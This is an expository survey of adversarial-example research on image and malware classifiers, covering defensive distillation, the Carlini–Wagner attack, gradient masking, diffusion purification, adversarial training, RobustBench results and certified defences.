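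Grosse and colleagues then tried to protect the detector. Giving it fewer features, to leave the attacker less to manipulate, generally made it easier to fool. A detector trained only on manifest features misclassified up to 99% of the altered malware, compared with about 62% for the ordinary one. The manifest-only detector depended entirely on features that the attacker was free to add. Defensive distillation lowered the misclassification rate slightly, and retraining on adversarial samples helped most of the networks, though how much depended on the settings.

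## Defensive distillation and the attack that broke it

Defensive distillation did little for the Android malware detectors, but it appeared to protect image classifiers almost completely. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) that it cut the saliency map attack's success rate on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%. Within a year, Carlini and Wagner had found adversarial samples for every image they tried on networks defended this way. Distillation had made the gradients useless to existing attacks, but most of the adversarial samples still existed.

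### Training a network on another network's answers

Distillation began as a way to shrink networks. A developer trains a large network, records the probabilities it gives for each training image, and trains a small network on those probabilities instead of the original labels. The probabilities contain more information than the labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", from which the small network can learn that the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues gave both networks the same architecture because they wanted resistance to attack, not a smaller network.

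Both networks use a softmax with an extra constant, the temperature T:

Fᵢ = e^(Zᵢ/T) / Σₖ e^(Zₖ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Higher temperatures pull the probabilities together. If two classes have logits of 10 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.99995 at T = 1 but only 0.52 at T = 100. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network on the original labels at a high temperature.
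2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and save its probabilities.
3. Train a second network on those probabilities, still at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network into use.

To test this, Papernot and colleagues took 100 images from each dataset and tried to make the network misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes, changing at most 112 features per attempt. The table shows the share of the 900 attempts per dataset that succeeded.

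| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature and sometimes rose. Distillation also shrank the gradients. On CIFAR-10, their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 test images at T = 100, compared with 8 images without distillation. Papernot and colleagues concluded that the network had become smoother, so an attacker would have to change more of the input. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) also reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the fast gradient sign method's success rate on MNIST fell from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

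### Why the gradients vanished

The case for smoothness rested on the derivative of the softmax at temperature T:

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · Fᵢ · Σₖ Fₖ (∂Zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂Zₖ/∂xⱼ)

The factor 1/T makes every derivative smaller as the temperature rises. Papernot and colleagues argued that the weights preserve this lower sensitivity after the temperature returns to 1, though they said the point needed further analysis. Their calculation holds the logits fixed, but training changes them. If the logits are divided by 100 before the softmax, the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger, because smaller ones would give less confident answers. The logits stay that large when the temperature returns to 1 and the division stops.

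For example, suppose a classifier has one input pixel and two classes, and the correct class leads the attacker's target by 10 logits. Raising the pixel by δ reduces the lead by 50δ, so the label changes at δ = 0.2. The target's probability starts at about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.000045, and its derivative is about 50 times that, or 0.0023, which is small but usable.

Distillation at T = 100 roughly multiplies all the logits by 100. The lead becomes 1,000 and shrinks by 5,000δ, so the label still changes at δ = 0.2. But the target's probability is now e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, which Papernot and colleagues used, is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability and its derivative to zero until the lead drops to about 104. The gradient an attacker would follow is therefore zero for almost nine-tenths of the way to the boundary.

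Multiplying every logit by the same positive number never changes which one is largest, so it can't change the label of any input. Real distillation also moves the boundary somewhat, because it retrains the network, but it does make the logits much larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

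### Repairing the saliency map attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first broke the defence with a small change to the saliency map attack. They divided the logits by T before applying the softmax, which brought the gradients back, and then differentiated the resulting probabilities F̂. They also replaced the product in the saliency score with a difference, and chose one pixel at a time by maximizing

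2 · ∂F̂ₜ/∂xₚ − Σⱼ ∂F̂ⱼ/∂xₚ

Since probabilities sum to 1, this picks the pixel with the largest derivative for the target class t. On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack reached its target 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner admitted that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks. The results are still hard to reconcile with the claim that distillation makes a network more robust.

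The attacker might not know T but can estimate it well from the size of the logits. Dividing the logits by any number that brings them back to an ordinary range should restore the gradients.

Carlini and Wagner's explanation of the original failure is less convincing for the version of the attack that differentiates logits. They reported that this version also fails on distilled networks, and argued that larger logits magnify the weight it gives to classes the network has no chance of predicting. But multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the ranking of pixel pairs, so larger logits alone can't explain the failure. Wiyatno and Xu later found that all their logit versions fooled networks distilled at T = 100, without any correction for temperature.

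The fast gradient sign method can still attack a distilled network if it aims for a specific wrong class. The gradient of the standard loss, which Combey and colleagues used to repair the saliency map, is zero for the correct class once that class's probability has rounded to 1. For a target class t, the gradient is the correct class's logit gradient minus the target's, which does not vanish. The software has to compute this loss directly from the logits, because it can't use the logarithm of a probability that has rounded to zero. This supports the argument in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) that distillation is inherently unable to stop targeted attacks, including ones older and simpler than Carlini and Wagner's.

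### The Carlini–Wagner attack

A month after the repair, Carlini and Wagner published a new attack that looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. It comes in three versions, for L0, L2 and L∞ distance, and the other two build on the ideas in the L2 version. The attacker wants to

minimize ‖δ‖₂² such that the network labels x + δ as t, and every pixel of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

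Gradient descent can't work with a yes-or-no condition such as "labels x + δ as t". Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a function of the logits:

f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

With κ = 0, f measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest logit among the other classes, and it is zero once the target's logit is at least as high. The remaining classes don't affect it. A positive κ makes the search continue until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ.

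They chose this function after comparing seven, and the comparison shows that saturated probabilities hamper attacks on ordinary networks too. On an undefended MNIST network, attacks using this formula always reached a random target with logits, but only 44% of the time with probabilities. Along the path from an image to its adversarial version, the target's logit rises almost in a straight line, while its probability stays close to zero and then rises sharply.

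The attack then minimizes the distance and f together:

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The constant c sets the weight given to progress towards the target relative to keeping the change small. In the one-pixel example, this expression is δ² + c · max(10 − 50δ, 0). At c = 0.004 the minimum lies at δ = 0.1, halfway to the boundary, so the attack fails. At c = 0.008 it lies at δ = 0.2 and the attack succeeds. In a real network, if c is much too large, the distance has almost no effect on the first steps, so the search moves quickly towards the target and ends up with a larger change than it needs.

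Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest c that works, trying a smaller value after each success and a larger one after each failure. In their comparison of the seven functions, they ran 20 rounds of this search, each with 10,000 steps of Adam, a fast variant of gradient descent.

The search for c also compensates for the larger logits that distillation produces. With logits 100 times larger, the one-pixel attack needs c = 0.00008 instead of 0.008, and it finds the same δ of 0.2. The attacker doesn't need to know the temperature, or even that the network is distilled.

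To keep pixels in range, the attack optimizes a new variable w for each pixel:

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0 it is 0.5, and at w = 2 it is 0.98. Cutting off out-of-range values after each step would also keep pixels legal, but it interferes with optimizers that carry momentum from one step to the next. The attack can also start from several random points near the image, in case one search gets stuck. Finally, it rounds each pixel to one of the 256 levels an image file can store. If the rounded image no longer fools the network, a short search over neighbouring levels fixes it.

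The L∞ version needs another trick because L∞ distance measures only the largest change to any pixel. Gradient descent reduces that change, another pixel's change becomes the largest, and the search goes back and forth. Carlini and Wagner instead penalize every change above a threshold τ. They lower τ by a tenth whenever all the changes fall below it, and stop when the search can no longer keep them there. The L0 version is the elimination method that beat the saliency map attack, and it runs the L2 attack in each round to decide which pixel to freeze.

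All three versions succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. The table gives the average distance to an adversarial sample with a randomly chosen target.

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, where they also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found no relation between temperature and distance (correlation −0.05). But it understates the effect on CIFAR-10, where distillation raised the L2 and L∞ distances by about 80%. Even so, the increased L∞ distance is only about 6 of the 255 steps between black and white, and a defence that leaves every image open to a change that small has failed.

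Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the defended network's gradients. They attacked an ordinary network with a high κ to get samples that it misclassified very confidently, then gave those samples to the distilled network. At κ = 40, the distilled network misclassified nearly all of them. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough, so distillation made the transfer slightly harder. This method puts an attacker without the training data at a disadvantage, because it needs a second network for the same task, and they trained theirs on MNIST images. The direct attack needs only the parameters and a starting image.

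Papernot and colleagues had warned that other attacks might succeed, and named several to try. They also wrote that it was "not clear" how an attacker could exploit knowing about the defence, but dividing by T turned out to be enough.

### Nine published defences, attacked again

Defensive distillation is a form of gradient masking, which many later defences also relied on. *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) applied the same optimization approach to 14 defences and broke them all. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine papers that claimed robustness against white-box attackers, all accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that each paper had set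 for the attacker.

Some of the defences first pass the input through a function that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for instance, turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding in the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing gradients. For functions that return something close to the original image, such as JPEG compression, they computed gradients as if the function left the image unchanged. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong but point in roughly the right direction, and taking many small steps makes up for the error.

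Other defences act at random, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. The attacker can average the gradients over many runs, since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. One defence resized each image at random and padded it with zeros. Its designers had called an attack over a wide range of random choices "computationally impossible", but averaging produced altered images that got the attacker's chosen label in ten runs out of ten.

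Another group of defenses ran the image through a long computation that makes gradients vanish or explode. Attackers can skip that computation during backpropagation, or search directly among inputs that it leaves unchanged.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
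| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with the nearest one that a generator network can produce, was only partially broken. The attack succeeded on 45% of MNIST images. Athalye and colleagues showed that a perfect version of Defense-GAN would fail because the generator can produce adversarial samples, but the real version doesn't always find the nearest image, and this spoiled many of the attacks. The two defences that didn't mask gradients both trained networks on adversarial samples, and the new attacks couldn't push the accuracy of either defence below what its designers had claimed.

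Image quilting, one of the broken defences, contains data as well as parameters. It rebuilds a picture from patches of clean images, so an attacker needs those patches to run an exact copy. Athalye and colleagues noted that the defence may be stronger against someone who doesn't know the exact quilting process. This is a rare case where keeping data from the attacker might help, though they did not test it.

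By 2020, researchers who proposed a defence usually tested it with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had tested them this way. No single strategy worked on all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and must be tailored to each defence.

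### Cleaning the input with a diffusion model

The most prominent recent defences of this kind use diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into a realistic image through many small denoising steps. To clean a suspicious input x, the defender first mixes it with random noise ε:

x* = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image is kept when noise is added. At α = 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, about ten times the size of an adversarial change of 0.03. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The defense is meant to remove the adversarial change along with the noise.

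Purification presents an attacker with randomness and a very long computation, two obstacles that Athalye and colleagues had already overcome in other defences. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that purifiers with few noising steps were vulnerable, partly because their gradients are easier to compute. Purifiers with more steps resisted attacks better, up to a point, but also damaged clean images. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) isolated the effect of randomness by testing purifiers against an attacker who can predict the random draws. It concluded that these defences evade attacks through randomness rather than by removing adversarial changes.

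Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, traced much of the remaining robustness to faulty tests. Storing every denoising step takes too much memory, so attackers recompute the steps when they need gradients. Kassis and colleagues found mistakes in every earlier implementation of this recomputation that they checked. In one, a software library rounded the time steps, so the backward computation ran the denoising network with slightly different time values than the forward computation. Earlier attacks had also averaged over too few random draws.

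Most researchers had also purified the final adversarial image only once. Suppose a purifier gives the right label for an adversarial image 90% of the time. The attack will probably fail in a single test, but someone who can submit the image ten times has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting the wrong label at least once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already raised this problem. Kassis and colleagues suggest purifying the image several times and taking a majority vote. With ten copies, six or more would have to get the wrong label, which in this example happens about once in 7,000 tries if the copies fail independently.

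They then tested DiffPure, a standard purifier, on 256 CIFAR-10 images, using the standard test suite AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 per pixel. With corrected gradients, only 17.19% of the images were classified correctly in all ten purifications, and 39.45% under a majority vote. They made the same correction for MimicDiffusion, which builds a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%, but the original test had missed the gradient through the guidance, because standard software leaves out the second derivatives it requires. With that gradient included, robust accuracy fell to 2.73% when a single failure among 128 purifications counted as a success for the attacker, and to 25.78% under a majority vote.

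Wang and colleagues had argued that averaging gradients over all random paths misleads the attacker, and built a more selective attack. Kassis and colleagues tested this attack with corrected gradients and found that it hardly improved on the ordinary attack against DiffPure under a majority vote, and did worse against another purifier. So the main obstacle seems to have been errors in the gradients.

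To beat the majority vote, Kassis and colleagues used smooth changes that spread across neighbouring pixels, which are harder for noise to hide than speckle. This cut DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and zero on ImageNet. These results are weaker evidence against DiffPure's original claims, because the attack doesn't limit how much each pixel can change. It only has to stay below a threshold on LPIPS, a measure that estimates how different two images look to people. An attacker has no reason to respect a per-pixel limit, so the result still matters for security. But under the original per-pixel limit, purification with a majority vote retains some robustness.

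In response, *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard purifiers score 0.0% on CIFAR-10 under the smooth attack, while its own method remains substantially more robust. Its test averages over 20 random draws, whereas Kassis and colleagues used 128. The history of purification is also a good reason to wait until other researchers have attacked *TARO* before relying on its result. *TARO* also withstood samples made for a different purifier, but this is weak evidence because an attacker with the parameters would target *TARO* itself.

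### What a fair test requires, and what masking costs an attacker

A defender has the harder job because one new attack can break a defence that survived all the earlier ones. Several of the broken defences had been tested in good faith, but following the advice of Athalye and colleagues would have revealed many of the problems. A paper should state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, and claim a specific accuracy under those conditions. It should release the code and a trained network so that others can check the claim. The final test should come after the last change to the defence and include attacks built for that defence.

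Researchers should also combine attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools a network on 40 images out of 100, and another fools it on 40 others. Each attack alone leaves the network with 60% accuracy, but an attacker who tries both reduces it to 20%.

Certain results suggest that masked gradients are making a network look safer than it is:

- A single large gradient step works better than many small ones.
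- Attacks without access to the network's internals beat attacks that use them.
- Random guessing finds adversarial samples that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising the budget doesn't raise the success rate, or an unlimited budget still leaves some images correctly classified.

Distillation showed the second sign, because adversarial examples made on an undefended network fooled the distilled network, while attacks using the distilled network's own gradients failed. None of these checks is conclusive. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, finds that the field still has no single procedure for detecting gradient masking in every kind of system.

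Masking does make attacks take more computation. The L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack is typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks, though no image took more than a few minutes. Purification adds much more computation. With 100 steps and ten random draws per step, Kassis and colleagues may have to run and differentiate 1,000 purifications for one image. Athalye and colleagues nevertheless argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. That is right for measuring robustness, since the adversarial sample exists either way. In practice, the extra computation might deter someone who needs millions of samples, but probably not someone who needs only one.

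The defender also has to do extra computation, and for every input, including the harmless ones. A majority vote over ten copies requires ten purifications for every picture submitted. The most lasting obstacle for attackers is probably the expert work of finding out why the gradients fail, and only the first attacker has to do it. Kassis and colleagues have published their corrected software, so the next attacker can start from there.

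They suggest that future purifiers could follow random dynamics that the defender keeps private. An attacker would then have all of the computation except the secret part, and the defence's designers would have to show that this part does more than hide the gradient.

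## Classifiers trained on adversarial samples

The two defences that withstood attacks by Athalye and colleagues both used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it to label the resulting adversarial samples correctly. An attacker with the finished parameters can compute accurate gradients but will still fail on many images, because fewer adversarial samples exist within the limit on how much each image may be changed.

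### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the method into one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Inside the brackets, an attacker picks the change δ that raises the loss L the most without exceeding the budget ε. The developer picks the parameters θ that minimize the average (E) of this worst loss over images x and their labels y.

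If the worst loss for an image is low enough, no change within the budget can fool the network. But nobody can compute the worst loss exactly for a large network. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that finding a network's exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even with a single layer, meaning no fast method is known. So developers have to train against the best attack they have the computing power to run.

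Mądry and colleagues chose projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step and pulls the image back inside the budget each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection. For an L∞ budget, if a feature has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection resets it to the nearest allowed value.

A made-up classifier with two inputs and one ReLU neuron shows why several steps can beat one. Suppose the correct class leads its rival by

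lead = 1.85 − 2x₁ − x₂ + 3 · max(0, x₂ − 0.6)

The input is (0.5, 0.5), where the lead is 0.35, and the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.2. At this point, raising either feature lowers the lead, so the one-step attack raises both by the full 0.2. But the neuron switches on along the way, the lead at (0.7, 0.7) is still 0.05, and the attack fails. PGD with a step size of 0.15 succeeds in two steps:

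1. It moves to (0.65, 0.65), where the lead is 0.05. The neuron is now on, so raising x₂ increases the lead, while raising x₁ still lowers it.
2. It raises x₁ and lowers x₂, which gives (0.80, 0.50). Since x₁ is now 0.3 away from its original value, the projection resets it to 0.70. The lead at (0.70, 0.50) is −0.05, and the classifier gives the wrong label.

In each round of adversarial training, the developer runs this attack on a batch of images, starting from a random point near each one, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this also lowers the worst-case loss if the network is smooth and the attack has found the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition quite holds, but the loss still fell steadily in their experiments. On CIFAR-10, they used seven attack steps, each changing a pixel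 value by up to 2/255 of its range, with a total limit of 8/255. Each update therefore took about eight forward and backward passes through the network instead of one.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around the same image to see whether it was missing stronger adversarial samples. The runs ended at points far apart but with nearly the same loss. The paper conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, so a network that resists PGD should resist them all.

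How well adversarial training worked depended on the attack used and the size of the network. With large budgets, networks trained on one-step samples learned to handle only that narrow set of samples and had no defence against PGD. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

Their large CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly after adversarial training, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. The adversarially trained version labelled 45.8% correctly under a 20-step attack.

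They also measured how much the attacker gains from having the parameters. An attacker with the architecture and the training data, but not the parameters, could train a second network on adversarial samples in the same way and attack that one instead. With seven-step PGD, this left the original network's accuracy at 64.2%. The same attack using the original network's parameters needs no training data, and it lowered accuracy to 50.0%. If the attacker trained the second network without adversarial samples, accuracy fell only slightly, to 86.0%.

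### An attack with nothing to tune

PGD's results depend on the step size, the number of steps and the loss function, and a developer with a defence to promote has little reason to search for better settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks, and an image counts as fooled if any one of them succeeds:

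1. Auto-PGD with the standard classification loss. The first steps are twice the size of the budget. At set points during its 100 steps, the attack halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best image so far.
2. Auto-PGD with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
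3. FAB, which also follows gradients towards nine wrong classes but looks for the smallest change that works.
4. Square Attack, a random search with 5,000 queries that uses the network's output scores and no gradients.

The new loss is not affected by very large logits, which defeated earlier attacks on distilled networks:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. It is negative while the label is correct and positive once it is wrong.

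For logits of 10, 4 and 2, with the first class correct, the ratio is −(10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = −0.75. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the ratio at −600/800 = −0.75, but reduces the standard loss from 0.0028 to about e⁻⁶⁰⁰, which the computer rounds to zero. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the ratio either, because the constant cancels in both differences. The ratio needs at least three classes, so it can't be used to test a two-class network such as a malware detector.

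One published CIFAR-10 defence labelled 81.30% of clean images correctly. Auto-PGD lowered this to 79.67% with the standard loss and to 41.16% with the new loss. The Carlini–Wagner attack's plain difference of logits also avoids most of the rounding problem, but across many networks it was sometimes as much as 21 points worse than the new loss's ratio and never more than 5 points better.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published papers. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight. For the remaining network, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had obtained theirs by running PGD from 180 starting points.

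The most robust networks all used some form of adversarial training, but so did some of the networks that failed. The largest drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 66.9% to 26.93%, was in a network from a paper on "bilateral adversarial training". The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues released fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, a good result for a three-year-old defence against new attacks. Their conjecture about PGD held up fairly well for their own network but badly for many others.

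Even a well-designed attack can fail because of its implementation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor et al., 2025) summarizes results from AttackBench, which covers 102 attacks and nine networks. An attack scores 100% if, at every budget, it lowers accuracy as far as the best attack tested. Auto-PGD was among the few that came close on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but its CIFAR-10 score was 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A developer who used the weaker implementation could easily overestimate a network's robustness.

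These scores compare attacks only with one another. If all 102 missed a smaller perturbation, the benchmark would not show it.

### Where the defence stands

Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack to rank published defences on a public leaderboard named RobustBench. They assume that the attacker knows the network completely. AutoAttack doesn't use the training data, so the results apply directly to an attacker who has only the parameters. The leaderboard's creators also offer more than 80 of the networks, including their parameters, for download.

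The leaderboard includes only classifiers that have useful gradients, make no random choices and don't run an optimization loop on each input, because defences that break these rules often just make attacks harder to run. AutoAttack can still miss adversarial samples, so a second column lists the lowest accuracy found with any attack. Both columns are upper limits on robust accuracy, since a better attack could lower them.

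*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained networks on four of the leaderboard's tracks with undefended networks. CIFAR-100, one of the datasets, is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The last two columns give the average loss of accuracy on clean images, in percentage points.

| Track | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Lost against the best undefended network | Lost against the same architecture, undefended |
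|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

The last column is the fairer measure of how much the defence reduces accuracy, because it compares networks with exactly the same architecture, whereas the best undefended networks often have newer designs. It covers only the 90 networks for which Bunzel found a published result for such a comparison. The reduction is clearly larger when there are many classes.

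For comparison, the undefended CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench labels 94.78% of clean images correctly, but 0.0% under AutoAttack. Even the average adversarially trained network is much more accurate under attack.

The averages cover networks published between 2018 and 2024, and the best networks do much better. Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, but the robust figure is too high. MeanSparse is an adversarially trained network with an added component that suppresses small variations in its internal features. A later attack used a smooth substitute for that component when computing gradients, much as Athalye and colleagues had done with thermometer encoding. According to RobustBench, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the same network without the added component.

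The same thing happened twice more. A second CIFAR-10 network with this component fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the original's 71.07%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench shows a fall from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the original's 42.66%. In all three cases, the apparent gain was due to gradient masking. Bunzel's ImageNet leader, with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy, uses the same component, so its robust accuracy is also suspect.

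That leaves the plain network at the top of the CIFAR-10 track, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. AutoAttack can therefore find an adversarial version of about 21% of the images the network normally gets right. If an attacker has ten suitable images to choose from, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one will work is about 91%. An attacker who holds the parameters can find out which one works before submitting anything.

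Bunzel found no network on the leaderboard newer than 2024, but researchers are still proposing improvements. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module that rescales a network's internal signals. On a modest CIFAR-10 network, the module raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 47.28%. Accuracy rose much more under 20-step PGD, a weaker attack, from 49.12% to 58.66%, so part of the gain may be masking. An attack built for the module might reduce the three-point gain under AutoAttack.

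### More data and larger networks

Most of the progress since 2017 has come with larger networks and more training images. RobustBench includes several comparisons in which little else changed. One method, trained with 100 million synthetic images, reached a robust accuracy of 58.50% with a small network, 63.38% with a medium one and 66.10% with a large one. With another method, the same large architecture reached 65.87% with extra data and 57.14% without it. The extra data helped about as much as moving from the small network to the large one.

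The current leader used 300 million synthetic images, about 6,000 times the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. An earlier method with 50 million synthetic images and a somewhat smaller network reached 70.69%, only three points less. The returns from adding synthetic images are evidently diminishing, though the two entries also differ in other ways.

Each training image also takes more computation than usual, because the developer has to attack it again every time the network trains on it. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, identifies this as the main obstacle to larger training runs. The attacker's computation does not rise in the same way, because AutoAttack takes a fixed number of steps per image and a larger network only makes each step slower.

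### Attacks that the training left out

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Training with an L∞ budget of 8/255 uses images in which every pixel changes slightly. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can change a single feature by 0.5, about 16 times more than any feature changes in training. Sparse attacks such as σ-zero exploit this kind of gap, even on robustly trained ImageNet networks.

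Mądry and colleagues were more optimistic. Their MNIST network, trained only on L∞ attacks, also resisted L2 changes of length up to 4.5. But they measured this with PGD, which is not fully reliable on that network. When Croce and Hein tested it, Square Attack lowered its accuracy to 88.56%, while both versions of Auto-PGD lowered it only to 90.57%. Such a gap is one of the signs of gradient masking. Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks they used, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks they tested.

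Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy in ordinary bad conditions such as fog. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The undefended network labelled 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unusually bad case, since adversarial training helps on average across the kinds of image damage in the collection these images came from.

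An attacker can also choose among attacks. Talluri cites a study by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could pick the most damaging type and strength for each network, accuracy fell below that of random guessing. That result depends heavily on how strong the strongest attacks were, since a large enough change will defeat any classifier. Still, it shows that a network with good average accuracy over several attacks can be vulnerable to an attacker who needs only one of them to work.

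### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated radius can alter the label the classifier gives a particular image. Because the proof covers every such change, it holds even if the attacker has the parameters, the training data or a new kind of attack. It does not cover changes outside the radius.

The simplest kind of proof tracks the range of values each part of the network can take. In the two-input classifier above, suppose the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.05. Then neither feature can exceed 0.55, and the lead is at least 1.85 − 1.10 − 0.55 = 0.20. Since the lead can't reach zero, the attacker can't change the label.

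This method is often too cautious because it takes the worst case for each term separately. With changes of up to 0.12, each feature can reach 0.62, and the calculation gives 1.85 − 1.24 − 0.62 = −0.01, so the proof fails. But the neuron switches on once x₂ passes 0.6, and the real minimum is 0.01, so the label is safe. These errors build up over many layers. Developers therefore usually train a network so that its ranges stay narrow, which can greatly reduce accuracy.

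Provable robustness reduces clean accuracy only slightly on MNIST. Croce and Hein describe a network with 98.38% clean accuracy and a proven robust accuracy of 93.32% at ε = 0.3. It was also the most resistant of all the MNIST networks they attacked. The loss is severe on CIFAR-10. A certified network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at ε = 8/255, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, less than half that of the undefended network.

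These two networks also allow a check on AutoAttack that comparisons between attacks can't provide, because the true robust accuracy must lie between the accuracy the proof guarantees and the accuracy measured under attack. For the CIFAR-10 network, these limits are 32.24% and 32.64%, so AutoAttack missed adversarial samples for at most 0.4% of the images. For the MNIST network, the limits are 93.32% and 93.96%. Attacks can evidently come very close to the true robust accuracy, at least on networks designed to be easy to analyse. No such lower limit is available for the leader at 73.71%.

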